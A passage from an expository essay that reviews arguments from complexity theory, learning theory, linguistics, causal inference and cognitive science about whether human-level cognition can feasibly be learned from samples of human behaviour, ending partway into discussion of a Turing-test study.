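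None of this makes human-level AI easy to build. A program could pass the formal test and still be useless, so proving that the test can be passed for human behaviour would not bring AGI any closer.

### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy thinks it is conceptually possible to reduce a hard problem to learning from genuine human behaviour, unless such learning is not hard. He describes three obstacles.

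First, a reduction needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The formal problem includes a set B_s of things people might do in situation s, but nobody has specified what the set contains. A definition might be unnecessary if human behaviour were so varied that it was almost arbitrary, but nobody has proved this, and the structure of language, images and chess is evidence against it. Guerzhoy would find such a proof very interesting.

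His example of an unlearnable source is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The repair would require showing that something similar arises naturally in human behaviour.

The second obstacle arises when one tries to find the hard cases within human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything computable. One could therefore argue that human behaviour includes running every possible algorithm, and that no learner could work out some of these algorithms from their inputs and outputs.

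Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms. Their working memory is small, so they write things down. If the written steps are in the data, learning may become much easier, just as it is easier to learn long division from worked examples than from answers alone. Without the steps, learning may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. His extreme case is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random string of the same length and never reuses that string. A person can do this by hand, and nobody who lacks the string can predict the result. But this only shows that hiding the right part of the data can make any learning problem impossible.

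People may also run only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. If the training data contains code for these, a learner has much less to work out. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has written code that generates human-like behaviour in general, or shown that anyone can.

He asks anyone who takes this approach to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself. Another problem for them is the theorem's low bar, since the learner only has to beat chance slightly on average over all situations. If a tenth of human behaviour consisted of unbreakable ciphers, a learner could do no better than chance on that tenth and still pass easily by doing well enough on the rest. The low bar makes the theorem more impressive when D can be anything, but harder to prove for people, because the learner would have to fail in nearly every situation. Someone could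 instead raise the bar and try to prove a different theorem, that no learner can match people on some important tenth of what they do. That result would be a serious obstacle to AGI.

The third obstacle is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show why every learner needs such a bias. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of them with their labels. The other two could be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four combinations are equally likely, even a sophisticated method will on average get one of the two right, the same as a coin toss. Averaged over every possible labelling, no method predicts unseen cases better than any other.

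In practice some methods do much better than others, because real-world labellings aren't random. The 2012 ImageNet network was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. If it learns to detect a cat's ear in one corner, it can detect one in the middle without relearning. This bias suits photographs, but it would hinder the network if somebody scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, even though the scrambled images would contain the same information.

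The no-free-lunch theorems and the Ingenia theorem describe different obstacles. In the eight-input example, the learner has no reason to prefer one guess over another, so more computing time won't help. Dr. Ingenia, however, knows that a short program fits her samples. With unlimited time, she could try every program up to K bits long and keep one that passes a test on fresh samples, but there are too many programs to try in practice.

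The theorem covers methods with any inductive bias and shows that each of them fails on some source, so inductive bias is not a gap in the proof itself, as Guerzhoy says. The bias matters when the result is applied to people rather than arbitrary sources, because a method could have exactly the bias that suits human behaviour. The method that prints the finished program is the extreme case, since everything is built in. Real methods have much less built in, and nobody knows how much is enough for human-level cognition.

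Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a suitable bias, but he knows of no proof that we can't. He refers to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that logic alone cannot guarantee that the future will resemble the past. If learning from experience works, it works because of how our universe happens to be. So someone who thinks it cannot work for human behaviour needs evidence about the universe, or at least about people.

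### Learners that may return longer programs

The theorem limits program length. Guerzhoy's objection would stand without that limit, but it matters how much of the hardness depends on it.

Hirahara's sources are no longer hard to learn once the learner may return programs much longer than n bits. To remove this limit, one would want to show that if NP problems are hard, then some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable even for a learner that may return any program of practical length.

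In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that a large class of reductions cannot provide such a proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes built on top of NP, each apparently harder than the last. Most complexity theorists expect that it does not collapse, much as they expect that P ≠ NP. The reductions covered by the result include the most common kind, which turns each instance of one problem into a single instance of another. Some more flexible reductions could still work, but they would also be a breakthrough in cryptography, because they would give a way to turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, and so rule out Pessiland. The result suggests that the usual tools won't get from NP-hardness to a theorem without a size limit,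 though it doesn't show that learning is easy.

Cryptography does provide such a theorem, but it requires a stronger assumption. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant worked out the details in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). One of their arguments uses RSA, a cipher with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and a private key for decrypting them.

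The public key is two numbers, N and e. To encrypt a number x, one raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. With a toy key of N = 33 and e = 3, 7 cubed is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. This gives one labelled example, with 13 as the input and "odd" as the label, because 7 is odd. An eavesdropper can make as many examples as she likes, since she chooses the numbers herself and needs only the public key.

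Now suppose the eavesdropper gives these examples to a fast learner. A short program can label every input correctly by decrypting it with the private key and checking whether the result is odd. If the learner returns a program that does even slightly better than chance, she can use it on messages that other people have encrypted. Cryptographers had already shown that a small advantage in guessing whether the original number was odd is enough to recover the whole number. The learner would therefore break RSA, however long its program was, because she only has to run it. Nobody knows a fast way to break RSA on an ordinary computer with a real key, where N has hundreds of digits.

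This matches Dr. Ingenia's low bar and removes the limit on her programs, except that they must be practical to run. Kearns and Valiant also showed that the rule behind the examples can be quite simple, such as a logical formula, a finite-state machine, or a circuit of fixed depth that closely resembles a small feedforward neural network. Van Rooij and colleagues chose much the same systems as the minimum that Dr. Ingenia's programming language must be able to express.

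So if RSA is secure, learning remains hard even when the learner may return a much larger program. But the new hard sources are ciphers, which people designed so that nobody could learn them from examples. The result therefore doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

Experience since then suggests that ciphers are not typical of what people want computers to learn. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits expected if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. "Most" is a matter of judgement, but if learning from examples were as hard in ordinary cases as in the worst ones, it would be difficult to explain why methods that translate languages and recognise faces have made no comparable progress against encryption.

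### What van Rooij and colleagues have said since

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. They come closest to one in their 2024 paper, where they demand that anyone who calls AGI inevitable produce a tractable method that is sure to find it. They say the Ingenia theorem makes such a method impossible.

The theorem rules out only a method that works on every source. The lack of a guaranteed method does not show that learning will fail. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network that learned to label photographs, though they had no proof beforehand that it would. Anyone who claims that learning from human behaviour is infeasible needs an argument about human behaviour.

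Van Rooij and Guest, two of the original authors, restated their position in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They treat it as established that training AI systems to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The preprint of their article does not cite Guerzhoy.

The theorem contains no such timescale. A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about five billion years, roughly the time the sun has left, to try every program 87 bits long. But a proof of intractability shows only that no polynomial-time method exists, and some methods that are slower than any polynomial are still much faster than trying every program. A method that took n^(log₂ n) steps would finish in under an hour on the same computer for n = 87. For n = 24,000 it would need more than 10⁶³ steps, so a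 comparison with the life of the sun would understate the time needed. These figures apply only if human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". They rule out only human-level performance across domains. This fits the evidence from image recognition better than a flat denial would, but the distinction is hard to derive from the theorem. The formal problem involves strings of bits, with no distinction between strings from one domain and strings from many. If well-circumscribed tasks are learnable because they have structure that a learner can exploit, then human behaviour as a whole might have such structure too. To show that it doesn't, van Rooij and Guest would need to identify something about general cognition, beyond the length of its inputs, that makes it harder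 to learn than well-circumscribed tasks.

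## Arguments that samples of behaviour carry too little information

The Ingenia theorem is about a search that takes too long, even if Dr. Ingenia's samples contain everything she needs. According to other arguments against learning from samples, the answer isn't in the samples.

Two ciphers from the previous section show the difference between lacking time and lacking information. An eavesdropper who has an RSA public key has enough information to read every message encrypted with it, because the public key determines the private one, which she could find by trial and error if she had enough time. More time wouldn't help her read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because every message of the same length fits what she intercepted equally well.

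An information limit is in one way more solid than the Ingenia theorem, because it doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as NP ⊄ BPP. But it applies only to a particular kind of data, and may not constrain a learner that gets another kind.

A learning problem can be computationally intractable even when the data contain enough information to solve it. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes a recent result of this kind by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The task is to learn a regular language, meaning a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise. The learner sees strings from the language, with notes on whether each opening segment is itself in the language and which symbols could come next. The notes contain enough information to determine the language, but learning it from them remains intractable.

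### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning a language from examples of its sentences. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004), by the philosopher Kent Johnson, explains it in detail. Gold treats a language as a set of strings. A teacher picks one language from a list that the learner knows and reads out its sentences in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every sentence comes up eventually. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded, and it may use unlimited memory and computing time.

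Gold's standard example is a list containing every finite language and at least one infinite one, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) calls a super-finite collection. No learner can succeed on every language in such a list. To see why, take languages whose only letter is *a*:

- L₁ contains only *a*.
- L₂ contains *a* and *aa*.
- L₃ contains *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and so on.
- L∞ contains every string of *a*'s, however long.

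The teacher starts by repeating *a* until the learner guesses L₁. Then the teacher adds *aa* and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses L₂, then adds *aaa*, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, the teacher repeats the same strings forever, and the learner has failed on a finite language. If the learner always makes the next guess, the teacher eventually presents every string of *a*'s. The language is then L∞, and the learner has failed because its guesses never stop changing.

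The problem would be solved if the teacher also read out strings that are not in the language and labelled them as wrong. The learner could guess L∞ until it heard that a string is wrong, then switch to the largest language that fits everything it has heard. If the language is L₃, it would settle on L₃ as soon as it heard that *aaaa* is wrong. Without these corrections, a learner that guesses L∞ too early never hears anything to contradict it.

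### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists have long argued that children end up knowing more about grammar than the sentences they hear could have taught them, so some of this knowledge must be innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Johnson's example is a child learning English who comes to think that "Kicked Mary the boy" is also a good sentence. Nothing she hears will contradict her unless somebody corrects her. He sets out the version that relies on Gold's theorem as follows:

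1. If nothing restricts the languages a child can consider, then either children receive corrections or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such restrictions must be innate.
3. Children don't receive corrections.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate restrictions on the languages children can learn.

Johnson objects that "learnable" changes meaning between the first premise and the fourth. In Gold's sense, a learner must succeed with every possible teacher, including a malicious one, but has no deadline. In the everyday sense, an ordinary child in ordinary surroundings must learn something close enough to the local language by about age five. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.3 million sentences. Neither sense implies the other, so a theorem about the first doesn't establish a premise about the second. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness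 theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't affect the ordinary use of calculators.

The theorem is also about lists of languages, not the complexity of any one language. A learner that always guesses English succeeds on a list containing only English, just as a method that prints a finished program succeeds at Dr. Ingenia's task. Even an infinite list of very complicated languages is learnable if no two of them share a sentence, because the first sentence the learner sees identifies the language.

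Gold's obstacle does not apply to Dr. Ingenia either. Her program's length is limited, so there are only finitely many candidates, and Gold showed that every finite list is learnable in his sense, as *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to search the list.

The poverty of the stimulus counts against AI only if machines lack the innate restrictions. Even if they lack them, the argument implies that a learner with the right restrictions can learn a language from the sentences children hear. An engineer who discovered the restrictions could build them in, and one who didn't could supply corrections. So the argument supports at most the narrow claim.

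### When the teacher isn't malicious

Real speakers don't choose their sentences to mislead a learner, so the learner can use the absence of certain sentences as evidence in place of corrections. Suppose that speakers of L∞ use a string of length *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, so that one sentence in eight is longer than three letters. If a learner hears 100 independent sentences and none is longer than three letters, L∞ becomes very hard to believe, because the probability of this under L∞ is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 600,000.

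Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi developed this idea in 2007. According to *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017), their learner can identify the right language from correct sentences alone, without tight restrictions on which languages it considers. It only has to succeed when some computable probability distribution generates the sentences. This restriction on the source of the sentences is essential. Some of Gold's critics proposed only that children notice when an expected sentence fails to appear. Johnson points out that this cannot get around Gold's theorem, which covers every learner, including those that notice missing sentences.

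*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that Chater and Vitányi's result doesn't make it feasible to learn every computable language. The objection is fair, but the paper concedes that the samples carry enough information. That returns the dispute to how much computing time learning takes, which depends on which languages people actually speak.

### Speaking without identifying

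Gold's learner has to identify the whole language, but a speaker only has to produce correct sentences, which turns out to be much easier. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan prove that for any collection of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a single algorithm can eventually produce only new, correct sentences of whichever language the teacher picked.

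Suppose each "sentence" is a positive whole number. One language consists of all the odd numbers and 2, the next also includes 4, the next also includes 6, and so on, and a last language contains every positive whole number. The teacher can defeat any attempt to identify the language, as with the strings of *a*'s. But a learner that keeps printing odd numbers it hasn't heard yet will never make a mistake, whichever language it is. Most lists of languages aren't this convenient, but the theorem shows that generation is possible for them too.

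The learner in this example is correct but limited, since it never prints an even number. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that generation is as hard as identification in the strictest version of the problem, where the output must cover the full breadth of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem removes Gold's obstacle to producing correct sentences, but their algorithm can output any correct sentence, while human-level conversation also requires sentences that suit the occasion.

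Gold also proved that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) shows that a learner can if it also gets some information about the computation, such as a bound on how long it ran. The learner may need an enormous number of examples, though, because any such learner needs more than a polynomial number for some functions, even if it can watch the computation step by step.

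Charikar and colleagues show that identification needs little extra information. They attach a colour to every opening segment of every sentence. With an alphabet of *k* letters, *k* + 1 colours are enough to make any numbered list of languages identifiable, and two are enough if the languages are all infinite and regular. For the strings of *a*'s, one could colour the longest string in each finite language black and every other segment white. The learner guesses L∞ until it sees a black segment. If that segment is *aaa*, the language is L₃.

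They compare the colours to comments in computer code and to the steps of a worked proof. The comparison is suggestive, but whoever chooses the colours has to know the language already, and the learner has to know the colouring scheme for every language on the list. People did not write existing code comments to such a scheme. The result shows that a small amount of the right annotation can be enough, but it does not show that people provide it.

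### Impossible languages

If children have innate restrictions, some languages should be impossible for them to learn. Chomsky and his co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on distorted versions of it. In some versions, they shuffled or reversed the words. In another, they put the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural four words after the verb, because linguists often claim that no human grammar counts words.

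They trained five models on each language and measured how well each model predicted 10,000 new sentences in that language. The models learned English faster than the other languages and predicted it better. They did worst on a language made by randomly shuffling every sentence.

That last result shows little about GPT-2. A ten-word sentence has about 3.6 million possible orders, so random shuffling can add up to 22 bits of unpredictability that no learner could remove. Languages that use one fixed shuffle for each sentence length are more informative. The shuffle is reversible, so an ideal predictor would do exactly as well on these languages as on English. GPT-2 did worse, which means it learns the ordinary order somewhat more easily, or at least orders that keep related words close together.

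Later studies disagree about how far this preference goes. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 learned natural language more efficiently, with a final loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83, against 1.81 for a reversed version. The study trained only one model per language, so chance could account for some of the gap. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested many more distortions and several languages, and found that GPT-2 failed to separate possible languages from impossible ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the models' success with some impossible languages is enough to show that they don't learn as people do.

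That may be right, but it is a claim about how humanlike the learner is. A learner that could also master backwards English might still master English. The important question for the narrow claim is whether ordinary text contains enough information to learn English. Nobody in this dispute denies that GPT-2 learned much of English grammar from such text.

Chomsky and his co-authors also stress that a child learns from "minuscule data". Guerzhoy suggests they may mean that language models can't reach human level from a feasible amount of data, even if an infinite amount would be enough. If so, the obstacle is the amount of data, and engineers can give a machine far more words than any child hears. Data that is inadequate for one learner may also be enough for another with different built-in preferences.

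### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl's argument concerns cause and effect. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond any system that learns only associations, meaning which things tend to occur together. The theorem behind this view comes from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They distinguish three layers of questions:

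| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one layer are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher layer. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a causal system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

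Suppose that two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and are in the same state on 80 percent of nights. Both are on 40 percent of the time, both are off 40 percent of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs 10 percent of the time. At least two mechanisms would produce exactly these figures:

- X causes Y. A coin toss decides whether X is on, and a faulty circuit makes Y match it with probability 0.8.
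- Y causes X. A coin toss decides whether Y is on, and the circuit makes X match it with probability 0.8.

If an observer sees that X is on, the probability that Y is on is 0.8, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If the observer instead switches X on by hand, the probability that Y is on is still 0.8 if X causes Y, but 0.5 if Y causes X, because switching X then has no effect on Y. Pearl writes the first probability as P(Y=1 | X=1) and the second as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Watching the lamps for a million nights would give a more precise estimate of the first probability but would not show which lamp controls the other. Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that no amount of computing time, memory or data from the lower layer will help.

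Experiments can also fail to answer questions in the third layer. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with or without a certain pill. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. A trial would give the same result in both cases, so it couldn't show whether the pill helped a particular patient who took it and recovered.

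The theorem counts against learning human-level cognition from data only if three premises are true: human-level cognition includes answering questions about doing and imagining, the training data contain only the results of seeing, and the learner has no other source of causal knowledge.

The first premise has good support. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of whatever generates its data, regardless of its design or training. Robustly here means, roughly, that the agent still does well after its surroundings change. A machine therefore couldn't cope with a changing world on associations alone. But the theorem is compatible with machines learning causal models, and it implies that any robust agent that learns must have done so.

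The second premise is false of most text, because people write about what they did and what happened next, in repair manuals, clinical trial reports and complaints about neighbours. One sentence saying that Y usually came on when somebody switched X on by hand tells a reader something that a million nights of watching the lamps could not. This is consistent with the theorem, because the sentence contains information from the second layer. Reports can be wrong, though, and they don't exist for experiments that nobody has tried.

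The premise also fits Dr. Ingenia's task badly. If the situation is a question about the lamps and the behaviour is an electrician's answer, she only has to learn which answers go with which questions. This is an association, even though the electrician needed causal knowledge to give the answer. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned about lamps by watching them, but it doesn't rule out learning answers from people who already know how the lamps work.

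The problem returns when the samples leave out something the person knew. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but don't record how the patients looked. The patients who got the drug may die more often than the others even if it helps them. A program that learned from these records could wrongly classify the drug as harmful.

A randomised trial would remove this obstacle. A record of how ill the patients looked might also remove it, provided that nothing else affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. That condition is an assumption about causes that the data can't supply, which is why Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, say that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. An observer who knows that Y cannot affect X, and that nothing else affects both, can work out from the lamp data alone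 that switching X on gives Y a probability of 0.8. Engineers can build this kind of knowledge into a machine, contrary to the third premise.

A machine that can act can test for itself whether X causes Y. If it switches X on 100 times, Y should be on about 80 times if X causes Y, and about 50 times if not. Chance would typically move either figure by only four or five, so 100 trials should be enough to tell the two cases apart. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, at the second layer for this reason. Pearl's argument therefore counts against learning from observation alone and doesn't apply to a machine that can experiment.

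### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The model's training data contains only the form, not the things outside language that it relates to.

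They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A described similar things, so it replies with that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar question, and one of its suggestions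 was to punch the bear and then run to the store.

The octopus has read only two people's small talk, so its failure may not be due to having seen only form. If the cable had carried survival manuals and thousands of accounts of bear attacks, the octopus might have given good advice about sticks without ever seeing a stick, much as a person who has never met a bear can pass on what a manual says. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner doesn't have to memorise replies if it can find a rule that generates them.

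Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on arithmetic by asking it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. OpenAI published GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, in the same year as their paper, and it could do such sums.

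Guerzhoy draws two possible lessons from this. The limits of training on more text may have been further away than Bender and Koller thought, or a model may be able to learn something like a model of the world from text alone. He suspects that GPT-2's random-looking answers encouraged them to think of language models as devices that string likely words together. That picture leaves out rules that a model could learn, such as the rule for addition. There are a million ways to add two whole numbers between 0 and 999. A program that applies the rule can predict all the answers and takes up far less space than a table of them, so a learner that has to predict many sums benefits from finding the rule.

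One failed prediction doesn't refute the claim about meaning. Numbers may be a special case, because written sums already show most of the structure of arithmetic, whereas the word "coconut" doesn't show what a coconut looks or tastes like. Some facts about reference are missing from text. People in a mirror-image world would write the same sentences as we do, so a machine couldn't learn from text alone which side of a photograph is the left, but it could learn this from one labelled photograph.

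Bender and Koller also describe a harder case, in which a model learns from English text and a large collection of uncaptioned photographs, and then has to say how many dogs are jumping in a picture. They think this is impossible because nothing connects the words to the pictures. But the two collections might have enough structure in common for a learner to match them up. For instance, the text might include the fact that most people write with their right hand, and the photographs would show which hand most people use. Bender and Koller themselves mention programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They say that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

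Their third example is a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to predict what a program will output. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. A model that has to predict the next piece of a unit test will do better if it can work out what the program returns, even if nobody has told it what unit tests are for.

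If unit tests count as a connection to the world, ordinary collections of text aren't pure form, and the argument applies only to training data that AI companies don't use. If they don't count, pure form contains more than one would think from the story of the octopus. Either way, the argument covers less than the narrow claim, because behavioural samples need not be text. For example, a film of someone picking up a coconut after a friend says "pass me the coconut" contains the connection that the octopus lacked.

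Bender and Koller suggest connecting a model to the world by adding photographs, records of eye movements, and dialogues annotated to show whether the speakers understood each other. Yann LeCun likewise wants machines to learn from sensory data as well as text. Bender and Koller also think that large language models may become important components of a full solution. Their evidence from children suggests that feedback matters too. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to hear the sounds of Mandarin from brief contact with a speaker but not from recordings.

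## What models trained on human behaviour have shown

The Ingenia theorem and the arguments about missing information leave open whether machines can learn human behaviour in particular, so experiments are important. A single system that was trained only on samples of human behaviour and could do what people can do would refute the narrow claim, because it would show that learning human-level cognition from samples is feasible.

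Failures are harder to interpret. A system may fail because the task is infeasible, or because the system is too small or has seen too little data. Failures become good evidence for the narrow claim if they persist as engineers add data and computing power, particularly if the resources needed to handle longer situations grow as steeply as they would for an intractable task.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the work closest so far to Dr. Ingenia's project. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Many come from bandit tasks, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Others come from tasks that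 involve memory or planning.

Binz and colleagues then built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 percent of the original count. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

For their main test, they kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Before each choice, the model receives the record of what the participant has seen and done so far, and it gives each option a probability. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant actually chose. Lower scores are better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. They also tested the original Llama and a set of cognitive models, which are small mathematical models that psychologists design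 for particular kinds of experiment. Three further tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

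In the first test, Centaur gave participants' actual choices an average probability of 64 percent (geometric mean), compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. It also predicted people's choices in six other new experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model the same settings for all participants, but psychologists usually fit these models to each participant separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the test with three slot machines, the cognitive model used settings from a task with two, and its score of 0.98 is hardly better than the 1.10 it would get by guessing. On the logical reasoning questions, Centaur did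 better than Llama, but its score of 1.65 means it typically gave the participant's response a probability of only 19 percent.

The Ingenia theorem sets a low bar, but its formal test is poorly suited to judging Centaur on these experiments. The test counts any behaviour a person might produce as human-like. With two slot machines, people might choose either, so a program that tosses a coin is human-like every time and no program can do better. If the possible behaviours are instead all short strings of text, a program passes easily by naming one of the machines. Predicting which machine a particular person will choose is harder, and is a better measure of how much of human behaviour a model has learned.

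Centaur's success is evidence that people's choices in such experiments have structure that a model can learn. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using four experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model didn't, and used them to improve the simpler model. The improved model was a weighted average of two rules of thumb, one that counts the favourable ratings and one that favours the most reliable expert. It can be written in one line of mathematics, and it fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This counts against the idea that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, although choosing between two products is much simpler than most of what people do.

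### Predicting people and acting like them

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone presses the left button 50 times and then the right button 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 presses after the first. But if the program makes the choices itself, it will never switch buttons.

Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur complete whole experiments, responding to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly on average. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The researchers compared Centaur with a simple learning program whose settings they had chosen, so this result doesn't directly show how far Centaur is from people.

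The other two experiments did use human data. In the horizon task, participants have either one or six free choices between two machines. People with more choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they find out. Centaur didn't show this effect, although the task was in its training data. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not in the training data. In this test, participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

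Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the horizon task, and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore uncertain options about as much as they did. The two groups measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A simulated participant can earn as much as a person even if it doesn't change its behaviour when it has more choices left.

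Other critics tested Centaur's memory. According to University of Edinburgh lecture slides, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. Unlike a person, it either retained a whole list or lost all of it. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, adds that critics found superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur could help to predict reaction times, but they did this by fitting a formula that relates people's times to Centaur's uncertainty about each choice. Their result is compatible with Centaur giving absurd answers when it has to produce the times itself.

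Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input to test whether it understands its tasks or relies on superficial statistical cues. They concluded that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. People can usually do a new task as soon as somebody explains it, but a model that has learned what participants tend to do in familiar experiments may predict their behaviour well only until the instructions change.

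Some objections concern explanation rather than performance. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same method could fit data that didn't come from people. This matters to psychologists who want a theory of the mind. But the objection doesn't support the narrow claim, because a machine could do everything a person can without helping anyone explain how people do it.

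Newer evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed psychological theories by running experiments on participants that Centaur simulated, 25 per experiment. The paper compared the theories with the results of ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and reports that such theories can generalise to people. If so, Centaur's simulated choices carry some accurate information about human ones, at least in choices between two options.

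Centaur has learned a good deal about how people behave in certain experiments, but it doesn't generally behave like a person. Psych-101 is a narrow sample of human behaviour, limited to experiments that work as text. Most of them are about learning and decision-making, and the participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. Centaur's failures therefore show the limits of one model trained on limited data, and we can't infer from them what a better model could learn.

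### The Turing test

Conversation covers much more of human behaviour than playing slot machines does. In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine. Both try to pass as human, and the interrogator then decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The interrogator talked to the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages.

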